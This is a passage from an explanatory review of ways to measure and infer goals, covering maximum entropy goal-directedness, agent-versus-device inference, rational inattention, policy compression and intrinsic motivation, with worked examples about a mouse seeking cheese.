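$$\text{MEG} = -0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

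A mouse that always finds the cheese scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$ nats. In general,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \hat\pi(D \mid \text{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of most random policies from the second step, the sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$, $\text{pa}_D$ is what the agent can observe when it makes each decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options it has.

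The mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's moves. The two measures agree because this mouse goes left and right equally often, so an observer who cannot see the cheese can only guess at random. They differ when the cheese's side is easier to guess. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.10 bits, but MEG stays at 0.28 bits. For a mouse that always fetches the cheese from the same place, the mutual information is 0 and MEG is 1 bit (0.69 nats).

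### What changes the score and what doesn't

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. A researcher who instead fixed $\beta$ at 1 and used the softmax rule to predict the 80% mouse would beat random guessing by 0.17 nats per move with payoffs of $+1$ and $-1$. If she doubled the payoffs, she would do worse than random guessing by 0.12 nats per move, because the rule would predict far fewer mistakes than the mouse makes. MEG avoids this problem by refitting $\beta$, which halves when the payoffs double.

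The number $\beta$ can also be negative, so an agent that minimises a utility scores as highly as one that maximises it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19 nats. The reasoning is that failing so consistently is as unlikely to be an accident as succeeding. The difference between seeking and avoiding is crucial for understanding motives, but it is easy to recover from the fitted $\beta$, which is negative for the mouse that avoids cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest making MEG itself negative when an agent does worse than a random one.

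MEG is zero for an agent that acts at random, and it is never negative. Its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, and an agent reaches it by following a uniquely optimal policy, or a uniquely worst one. For ten moves with four possible directions each, the maximum is $10 \ln 4 = 13.9$ nats. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so a higher score on a longer task does not necessarily mean that an agent pursues its goal more strongly.

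MEG is better understood as a measure of the evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal and not acting at random. At 0.28 bits per move, 36 moves by the 80% mouse provide about 10 bits of evidence on average, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. But the evidence for a goal can be very strong even when the agent pursues it weakly. For example, this mouse still misses the cheese one time in five.

Finally, an agent scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect. This rule handles half of the problem of the mouse that learned to follow a lamp. Running left or right does not change the lamp's colour, so MEG for wanting the lamp to be red is 0. While the lamp still indicates where the cheese is, MEG for wanting cheese is rightly positive, at 0.69 nats. Once the experimenter breaks the link between lamp and cheese and hides the smell, no policy finds the cheese more often than any other, so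 MEG for cheese drops to 0. Nothing inside the mouse has changed, so a low score may be due to the agent's circumstances.

### Goals that nobody has specified

Sometimes a researcher suspects a goal but can't state it. For example, she might think a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For these cases, MacDermott and colleagues define MEG over a family of utility functions and take the highest score. If the only outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the family effectively has three members, because the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. For more complicated outcomes, a neural network can represent the utility function. The result depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher includes.

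The algorithm for a known utility function adjusts $\beta$ by trial and error. It starts with some value of $\beta$, computes the softmax policy by working backwards from the last decision, and compares that policy's average utility with the agent's. It then raises $\beta$ if the agent's average is higher than the policy's, or lowers it if the agent's is lower. For the 80% mouse, a model with $\beta = 0$ averages 0, below the mouse's 0.6, so the algorithm raises $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the model averages 0.76, so the algorithm lowers $\beta$, which settles at 0.69. The score has only one peak, so this procedure can't get stuck at the wrong value. For an agent that never makes a mistake, $\beta$ grows without limit, but the score still approaches its correct value.

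When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the neural network at the same time. It can then get stuck below the maximum score, so the score it finds is only a lower bound. Whether or not the utility function is known, researchers need to be able to run other policies in the agent's environment, and the computation may be too demanding for large environments.

### The CliffWorld experiments

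MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, but most of the top row is a cliff. With a probability of 0.3, the wind blows the agent an extra square up. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

In one experiment they varied how often an otherwise optimal agent moved at random. In the other, the agent was always optimal but its goal became easier, as they enlarged the goal from one square to a region extending two, three or four squares along both the top row and the right-hand column. They calculated MEG for the reward that the agent was actually pursuing, and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find:

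| Agent | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random moves | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |

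Agents that move at random more often generally score lower, as expected, but the score for the actual reward falls surprisingly quickly. An agent that follows the optimal policy nine times out of ten scores only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal agent with the smallest goal. This is probably because the softmax model assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas these agents make both at the same rate. A few random steps off the cliff greatly reduce the agent's average utility, so the fitted $\beta$ is low, and the model then predicts frequent mistakes everywhere. The learned utility can partly compensate, and its score falls only to 26.1. MEG therefore tests both whether an agent pursues a goal and whether it makes the kind of mistakes that the softmax rule predicts.

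Making the goal easier roughly halves the score for the actual reward, although the score rises slightly between lengths 3 and 4. Success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed when many policies would succeed. The score for the learned utility hardly changes. The optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the reward it was pursuing. If a motive is the goal that best predicts behaviour, this agent's motive differs from the goal the experimenters gave it.

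The result for goal length 1 also illustrates the lower bound. The learned utility scores 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the actual reward. If the neural network could represent the actual reward, a perfect search would have scored at least 37.8.

These small experiments ran on a laptop, in a world of 40 squares, and compared agents whose goals the researchers already knew. They show that the algorithm works and responds broadly as the theory predicts, but not that it can find the goals of a large AI system or an animal. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to later apply MEG to the internal states of neural networks.

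### Agents, devices and simple goals

MEG compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, which is easy to outperform. Even the mouse that habitually turns right, and has never noticed the cheese that is always there, gets the full 0.69 nats for cheese. To detect the habit, a researcher would have to compare the goal with a mechanical explanation.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison. They describe a system as a device if its behaviour follows from a rule that links inputs to outputs, and as an agent if its behaviour follows from a goal. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule:

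$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average probability that explanations of that kind give to the observed behaviour. In the most general version, an explanation that takes $\ell$ bits to describe has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so every additional bit halves its weight. Three examples come from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not help, because it does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the device description "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses moves with a neural network that takes an enormous list of numbers to describe as a device, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

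They tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle could want any one of the balloons, and would make mistakes at some fixed rate. As a device, it could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. The table gives the cost in nats of predicting each path, so the lower figure wins:

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
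|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly match intuition. A simple rule about turning predicts the path of the wall-following triangle far better than any of the four goals, although the triangle may seem to want to avoid the walls. The agent explanation won for the detour, even though the path took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was so hard to reach. For the path that changes direction, the agent explanation won only when the agent was allowed to switch goals. With a fixed goal it scored 92.1 (lower is better) and would have lost to the device explanation. A researcher who assumes that an agent's goal is fixed can therefore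 mistake an agent that changes its goal for a device.

The comparison depends on how each explanation is penalised for complexity, and no choice of penalty is obviously right. If a device can be any program, it can be a program that plans, so the penalty for the device explanation never exceeds the penalty for the agent explanation by more than the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest counting the length of an agent's goal twice to compensate. They accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and present their definition of agency as relative.

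Penalising long descriptions also stops a measure that searches for goals from choosing one that just lists the agent's moves. With enough freedom, a search can always find a goal that fits, such as "go left, then right, then right again". This goal predicts every move but is as long as the record itself. Suppose "get the cheese" takes 10 bits to state. For a mouse that never misses, it saves 1 bit per move compared with random guessing, so after ten moves it has saved as many bits as it took to state. The list of moves also saves 1 bit per move, but each move takes 1 bit to state, so the list never produces a net saving. MEG has no such penalty, so it avoids the problem only if researchers exclude the agent's own actions from the outcomes that the agent might want.

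The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of goal-directedness that favours simple goals in this way. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes its definition as similar to a simplified version of hers. The definition compares two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. An agent's goal-directedness is how many times more likely its policy is under the second method than under the first. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate this ratio. If the classifier assigns the second method a probability of 0.8, the ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, or 2 bits of evidence.

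In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed where it was. Policies that pursued a reward stayed put less often and kept more options open. Xu and Rivera then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving feedback on either one randomly chosen word fragment per text or every fragment. They treated the sparse feedback as analogous to a distant goal. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds of model apart, even after training on a different set of problems, so the kind of feedback leaves a trace in the model. Whether that trace relates to goals depends on their analogy, which they did not test separately.

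### Utility as a code for outcomes

All these measures compress a record of what an agent does. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, applied the same idea to the outcomes that the agent brings about. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes, using $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits for an outcome $x$. For any utility function with finitely many outcomes, we can choose a code in which better outcomes have shorter descriptions:

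$$P_M(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\alpha U(x')}}$$

$M$ is the model of the world that defines the code, and $\alpha$ can be any positive number. The length of each outcome's description is then a constant minus a multiple of the outcome's utility, so an agent that maximises its expected utility also minimises the average length of the description.

For the mouse, setting $\alpha = \ln 2$ makes the predicted probability of getting the cheese 0.8. Describing the outcome then takes 0.32 bits if the mouse gets the cheese and 2.32 bits if it misses. The average is 1.32 bits for a mouse that moves at random, 0.72 for one that gets the cheese 80% of the time and 0.32 for one that always gets it.

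Wentworth splits the average length into two parts. If $W$ is the distribution of outcomes that the agent actually produces, then

$$\mathbb{E}_W\big[-\log P_M(X)\big] = H(W) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(W \,\|\, M)$$

The first part, the entropy, falls as the outcome becomes more predictable, and the second falls as the world resembles the model $M$ more closely. If the entropy is fixed, maximising utility means making the world look like $M$, but that description is misleading if the entropy can change. The 80% mouse matches $M$ exactly, so its second part is 0 and its entropy is 0.72 bits. The perfect mouse matches $M$ less well, so its second part is 0.32 bits, but its entropy is 0 and its total is therefore lower. A commenter on the post, mattmacdermott, pointed out that the average description length is also one of the two terms in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's expected free energy, the quantity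 that agents minimise in his theory of active inference.

The main objection came from another commenter, localdeity, who argued that the number of bits saved has little to do with how much utility an agent gains. Suppose the world has $2^{100}$ possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Giving her what she wants shortens the description of the world only from 100 bits to 99.58, however much she hates the bad states. Wentworth replied that this is an advantage, because the small reduction reflects how easy she is to satisfy, and that the size of a utility has no meaning outside its own scale.

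Localdeity then gave an example about effort. Ten heavy rocks can be placed in a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. One person wants the rocks to fill the bottom row and another wants them to fill the top row. Both goals narrow down the positions of the rocks by the same number of bits, but the second takes much more work. Wentworth answered that the calculation should include the rest of the world, because energy is scarce and the energy spent on lifting rocks could have served other goals. That may be right, but it means that nobody can work out the difficulty of a goal from its bits without also modelling everything else the agent could have done.

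The objection does not affect the algebra. The generality of the result is a bigger limitation for the study of motives, because every utility function on finitely many outcomes has a matching code, including those that no agent has ever pursued. The equation can therefore restate a goal in bits but cannot show that an agent has it. Researchers still have to compare the goal's predictions with the agent's behaviour to show that, as MEG does.

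## The view that choices trade reward against the cost of information

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may want the cheese very much but dislike having to sniff around before every move. Similarly, a shopper who cares a lot about her diet would still lose an afternoon if she read every label in the supermarket. When finding out takes time or effort, the best plan is often to find out a little, act on it and sometimes be wrong.

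Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, put this idea into the language of information theory. The economist Christopher Sims wanted to explain why prices and other economic quantities respond sluggishly to news. He assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel with limited capacity. His agents could process a fixed amount of information and no more. In most later versions of **rational inattention**, agents can have as much information as they like but pay a constant price for each unit. An agent then chooses the policy that maximises

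$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, I(S;D)$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility, $I(S;D)$ is the mutual information between the situation and the agent's action, and $\lambda$ is the cost of one unit of information. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a reason for measuring the cost this way. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions and each question costs the same, the total cost is proportional to the mutual information. The agent chooses which questions to ask, so it never asks a question whose answer would not affect its action.

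Suppose the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, missing it is worth 0, and each bit of information costs 0.5. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

| How often the mouse finds the cheese | Information used (bits) | Cost | Average payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

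This mouse does best when it finds the cheese 80% of the time. Improving to 90% would gain it 0.10 in cheese but cost 0.13 in information. Finding the cheese every time would require so much information that the mouse would do no better overall than by guessing.

### The optimal policy

A little calculus gives the exact optimum. If the mouse finds the cheese with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises its payoff at a rate of $U$ and its cost at a rate of $\lambda \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. The mouse should stop when the two are equal, which is when $\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = U/\lambda$. At 80%, this gives $U/\lambda = \ln 4$, so $\lambda$ is 0.72 per nat, or 0.5 per bit. Matějka and McKay's general solution, published in 2015, is

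$$\pi(d \mid s) = \frac{P(d)\, e^{U(d,s)/\lambda}}{\sum_{d'} P(d')\, e^{U(d',s)/\lambda}}$$

where $P(d)$ is how often the agent takes action $d$ overall, averaged across situations. Mutual information is an average divergence from the agent's overall behaviour, so the agent in effect pays for departing from its usual mix of actions. It starts with that mix and shifts towards the better actions only as far as the payoffs justify.

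The overall action frequencies also depend on the policy, so we have to find both together. A standard algorithm starts with a guess at the frequencies, computes the policy they imply, averages that policy across situations to get new frequencies, and repeats.

The rational inattention rule includes $P(d)$, the overall probability of each action, and plain softmax does not. If the agent has no reason to distinguish between the options beforehand, every action is equally frequent and the two rules agree, with $1/\lambda$ as the rationality parameter $\beta$. Otherwise, a rationally inattentive agent leans towards the actions it usually takes.

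The rules also treat duplicate options differently. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a train and a red bus, and the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Plain softmax predicts that she will take the train a third of the time instead of half. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows that the buses are the same still takes the train half the time. A researcher who used plain softmax to infer her tastes would wrongly conclude that she had come to prefer the train, because her share of train trips didn't fall.

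### Keenness and cost

A second mouse that values cheese at 10 instead of 1, but whose cost of information per bit is also ten times as high, would still find the cheese 80% of the time. As Matějka and McKay point out, multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by it. A record of choices in one set of circumstances therefore determines only the ratio $U/\lambda$.

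Experimenters try to learn more by changing the reward while leaving the task alone. If they double the reward, the model predicts that the odds of finding the cheese will rise from 4:1 to $4^2$:1, a success rate of 94%. This separates a mouse that finds sniffing effortful from one with a poor nose, whose success would stay at 80% because it is already using all of its fixed capacity.

However, doubling the payoff doesn't distinguish the keen mouse with a high information cost from the indifferent mouse with a low one, since both improve to 94%. To compare how much they want cheese, we would need to measure that desire against something else, such as the shock each would endure to get it. Likewise, a mouse that already succeeds 94% of the time might be twice as keen as its neighbour or find information half as costly. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) allows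 the unit cost of information to vary with circumstances for this sort of reason. Clearly organised information, for instance, may take very little effort to use.

Inattention can also look like changeable tastes. Economists often use random utility models, in which people know what they are choosing but their preferences vary from one occasion to the next. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020) that, for a given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model if the researcher can choose a suitable measure of information cost. If a commuter takes the bus on some days and the train on others, we can't tell from those frequencies alone whether her preferences vary or she doesn't check the timetable.

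### When it is best not to look

If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 70% of the time, the first mouse's best policy is to go left on 95% of the trials with the cheese on the left and 56% of the trials with it on the right. It still finds the cheese 80% of the time overall. A plain softmax mouse would find it 80% of the time on each side, no matter how often the experimenter used that side.

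Once the cheese is on the left at least 80% of the time, the rationally inattentive mouse stops checking and always goes left. Its moves then carry no information about where the cheese is. But the mouse still values cheese as much as before, and if the experimenter went back to using both sides equally, the mouse should start checking again once it noticed the change.

If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, MEG still gives this mouse a score of 0.53 bits for cheese. But a mouse that turned left out of habit would get the same score.

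The 80% threshold is an instance of a theorem in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016). The paper studies a consumer who knows that exactly one of several products is good, and shows that she ignores any product whose chance of being the good one is too low. If three hiding places held the cheese 50%, 35% and 15% of the time, the cut-off for our mouse would be 17%, so it would never visit the third. We could not infer from the lack of visits whether the mouse likes cheese found there.

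As the cost of information rises, an agent can also stop considering an option and later consider it again. In an example from Caplin and colleagues, a consumer chooses between one safe product and several risky ones. She may buy the safe product when the cost of information is very high, because she can choose it without learning anything, or when the cost is very low, because she can turn to it after finding that all the risky products are bad. At costs in between, she never buys it. Engh (2026) used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at least cost, to re-derive the main results of Matějka and McKay and of Caplin and colleagues, and extended them to arbitrary sets of options.

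### Defaults and compressed policies

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, who work on decision-making in machines and people, developed a closely related theory of **information-theoretic bounded rationality**. Their agent starts with a default policy $p_0$ and pays for changing it. In a given situation, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_0)$$

The solution is $\pi(d) \propto p_0(d)\, e^{\beta U(d)}$, which is Matějka and McKay's formula with the default in place of the overall frequencies. The default can come from anywhere, including upbringing or an earlier task, and may not suit the current task. If a mouse turns left 90% of the time by default and $\beta = \ln 4$, it will turn left 69% of the time even when the cheese is on the right. A rationally inattentive mouse would have adjusted its default to how often the cheese is on each side. If we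 let Ortega and Braun's mouse choose the best default for its environment, the two theories make the same predictions.

Psychologists and neuroscientists use a similar model called **policy compression**. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, treat a policy as a channel that transmits information about the situation to the choice of action. They call the mutual information between situation and action **policy complexity**, and assume each person has a limited capacity for it. The best policy within that limit again multiplies an action's overall frequency by the exponential of its reward. People with less capacity should therefore favour actions they often take in other situations, even where those actions have no advantage. On this account, habit and repetition can be sensible ways to save memory.

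The model also assigns a cost to each individual choice, $\log \frac{\pi(d \mid s)}{P(d)}$. For the 80% mouse, a move towards the cheese costs 0.68 bits. A move away costs $-1.32$ bits, because the mouse makes that move less often in that situation than it does overall. The average over its moves is 0.28 bits, as before. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* applies this measure to real mice that turned a wheel to report whether a pattern had appeared on the left or right, with a larger reward for one side. Greater complexity went with weaker dopamine responses, so researchers who use dopamine as a measure of reward may also need to allow for the cost of the policy.

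### Habits in the laboratory

Lai and Gershman tested policy compression on 200 people recruited online. Participants saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a point. The study used three tasks, each comparing two conditions.

In the first task, one image appeared either as often as the others or three times as often. When it appeared more often, people pressed its key more often overall. As the model predicts, they also tended to press that key, rather than the other wrong one, when they made mistakes on the other two images. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations.

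The second task reveals the most about motives. For two of the images, two keys always earned a point, and one of those keys was also correct for the third image. People preferred this shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations, although both keys earned the same reward. A researcher who inferred rewards from these choices with plain softmax would conclude that people valued the shared key more, but policy compression explains the preference without any difference in value.

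In the third task, Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations, and people earned less. The mistakes that increased were presses of the most common key, for the image where it was the second-best answer. If people had just guessed more, the extra mistakes should have been spread over the keys.

The two comparison models, a standard learning model with a softmax rule and one that adds working memory, did not predict these biases. But a simple tendency to repeat frequent key presses would probably produce some of them too, without any trade-off between reward and information. Several versions of policy compression fitted almost equally well, and Lai and Gershman chose between them partly by comparing simulated learning curves with the real ones. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025)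 extends the model to tasks with many possible actions. It predicts that people with less time to respond will use fewer different actions and more often fall back on a "safety action" that is fairly good in general.

### Do people look harder when it pays?

Economists have tested the theory more directly. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out how people would choose if they acquired information optimally, whatever it costs them. They also showed that those costs can be inferred from choices only within limits.

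In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) applied such tests in four experiments with students. Each participant saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. Participants had no time limit, so anyone could have found the right answer by counting, but few did.

The first experiment tested whether adding an option can make an existing one more popular. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option *a* always paid 50 points. Depending on the participant's group, option *b* paid 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls, and 52 or 55 if there were 51. With so little at stake, counting the balls was hardly worthwhile. The experimenters then added option *c*, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and a participant who found 51 red balls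 would do best to choose *b*.

The 28 participants behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When there were 51 red balls, they chose *b* 28% of the time when *c* was unavailable and 56% of the time when it was available. No random utility model can explain this increase if the amount people learn stays the same, because adding an option then can't make them choose another option more often. A researcher who measured people's liking for *b* by how often they chose it would wrongly conclude that they liked it more when *c* was available, though neither the payoff from *b* nor, presumably, their taste for points had changed.

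The second experiment varied the reward. Fifty-two participants decided whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, 50 times at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. According to expected utility theory, each additional percentage point is worth the same to a participant, whereas a second $10 may be worth less than the first.

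Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. This counts against Sims's assumption of a fixed capacity, under which people could not learn more when the stakes rise. The answers of 81% of participants showed no significant violation of the general theory, in which information can have any cost. Some participants stayed near 50% accuracy at every reward level. They may have found counting intolerable or had little interest in the prize, but we can't tell which from their answers.

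In the third experiment, 54 people faced a version of the problem in which the cheese is usually on the left. They earned $10 for correctly saying whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, and the experimenters told them that one answer was correct 50%, 60%, 75% or 85% of the time. According to the theory, someone who is right 70% of the time when the odds are even should stop looking when one answer is correct 75% of the time, and always give that answer. Only 27% to 35% of those who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but most people who should have stopped looking did not.

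### Evidence against a constant price per bit

People seem to trade reward against effort, but mutual information may be the wrong measure of effort. In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean, 2013), participants responded less to incentives than they would if effort were proportional to mutual information. Under that formula, a person who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99% of the time for 40 points. In Dean and Neligh's second experiment, the average for 40 points was well below 80%.

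The same pattern appeared within individuals, which matters because averaging people with different information costs flattens the response to rewards and can exaggerate this failure. Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 of 221 cases, and significantly faster in 8.

Their fourth experiment showed a different problem. Its 23 participants only had to decide whether the number of red balls was above or below a cut-off near 50. Mutual information does not depend on how similar two situations are, so the formula predicts that people will make as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51. In fact, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50, as one would expect, since people can see at a glance that 60 red balls outnumber 40 blue ones.

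Researchers have proposed several other costs. One raises mutual information to a power, so that each additional bit costs more than the last. In 2013, Caplin and Dean suggested replacing Shannon's entropy with a more flexible formula. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) develops a family of costs based on a generalisation called α-mutual information. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) addresses the problem of similar situations, as does a proposal by the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, which groups neighbouring situations and adds a cost for telling apart those in the same group.

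Dean and Neligh fitted some of these costs to the combined data from their second and fourth experiments and compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The standard cost scored 1,689, and adding Hébert and Woodford's groups alone made no improvement. Combining the groups with a more flexible entropy reduced the score to 647. The 2023 journal version of their paper also rejects costs that are linear in Shannon entropy and favours a generalisation of this kind. The standard cost did better in *Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (Civelli, Deck and colleagues, 2018), where people chose how much to consume when their income was uncertain. They could reduce that uncertainty with signals, and more informative signals took more effort to process. Their choices were largely in line with rational inattention.

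The utility inferred from an agent's choices depends on the assumed cost of information. Suppose doubling the amount of cheese raises a mouse's success from 80% to only 85%. If the cost per bit is constant, the larger portion is worth 1.25 times as much to the mouse, so the second helping adds only a quarter of the value of the first. But if the cost grows as mutual information to the power of 2.4, the larger portion is worth twice as much, so the mouse values the second helping as much as the first. To find out which is true, an experimenter would need separate evidence of what the cheese is worth to the mouse or what it costs the mouse to look.

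## The view that information is itself what agents seek

In the theory of rational inattention, gathering information takes effort, and an agent does it only to get something else. But newborn babies wave their limbs without apparent aim, older babies babble with their voices and hands, and children playing for fun often choose the harder game. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) argue that extrinsic rewards such as food or money explain this behaviour poorly. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. An agent that cared only about the reward could therefore settle into a routine once it had learned enough, but healthy people and animals rarely do.

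A defender of extrinsic rewards can reply that exploring often leads to more food in the end, or that animals have many rewards that apply at different times. Moreno-Bote and colleagues object that something must then determine which reward applies when. If that is another reward, something must determine when it applies, and so on without end. They instead propose a single permanent objective that depends on information.

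Variable behaviour alone doesn't show that an agent seeks information for its own sake, since a mouse that wants only cheese also varies its moves when using information takes effort. The evidence for a separate drive is stronger when an agent gives something up for information it cannot use, as monkeys sometimes do.

An **intrinsic reward** depends on the agent's own knowledge, history or policy, so it can change while the world stays the same. For example, suppose an agent earns $-\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. An action it takes 90% of the time earns 0.15 bits, and one it takes 10% of the time earns 3.32 bits. If the agent starts taking the rare action more often, its reward for that action falls. By contrast, the extrinsic reward for fetching a piece of cheese stays the same however often a mouse does it.

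Rewarding an agent only for failing to predict what happens next can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), programs trained this way learned to play many Atari games, and one got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game. This shows that an agent can do well at a game without any reward for doing well, but not that animals have a drive to seek what they can't predict.

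### Surprise, information gain and novelty

Berlyne listed surprise and novelty among the properties that trigger exploration, and both now have formulas. To see how they differ, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin without knowing its probability of heads, $\theta$. At first the agent considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

**Surprise** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed:

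$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 P(o)$$

Before the first toss, the agent gives heads a probability of one half, so either result carries 1 bit of surprise. If the first toss is heads, the agent raises that probability to two thirds, and the surprise of the second toss averages 1.08 bits. Whenever heads and tails have come up equally often, the next toss again carries exactly 1 bit. The agent never gets better at predicting the coin, so its surprise stays at about 1 bit per toss.

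**Information gain** is how far the observation changes the agent's beliefs:

$$\text{information gain} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta \mid o)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)$$

Before the first toss, the agent's expected gain is 0.28 bits of information about the coin's bias, because the result has an uncertainty of 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits would remain on average even if the agent knew the bias. (The resemblance to the figures for the 80% mouse is a coincidence.) After ten tosses, half of them heads, the expected gain from the next one is 0.06 bits. After a hundred, it is 0.007 bits.

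A closely related reward is **learning progress**, the fall in the agent's prediction errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both ideas to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding the errors themselves, and then proposed rewarding their decline because random events never stop producing errors. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a shift from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The agent's average surprise starts at 1 bit and falls towards 0.47 bits, so it can make at most about 0.53 bits of progress. With the fair coin it makes none, because its first forecast was already right.

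**Novelty** measures how rarely the agent has encountered a state, whatever it can learn from it. A common version is

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, including the present one. The first head earns 1 and the fifty-first earns 0.14. The result depends on what counts as a state. If the agent treats the whole sequence of tosses so far as the state, it never encounters the same state twice, and its novelty stays at 1.

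### Empowerment

None of these rewards depends on whether the agent can affect the coin. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed in 2005 that agents seek influence instead. They wanted a single utility function that would suit any species, and noticed that animals, people and players of board games all tend to prefer positions from which they could do many different things. **Empowerment** is the channel capacity from an agent's next $n$ actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

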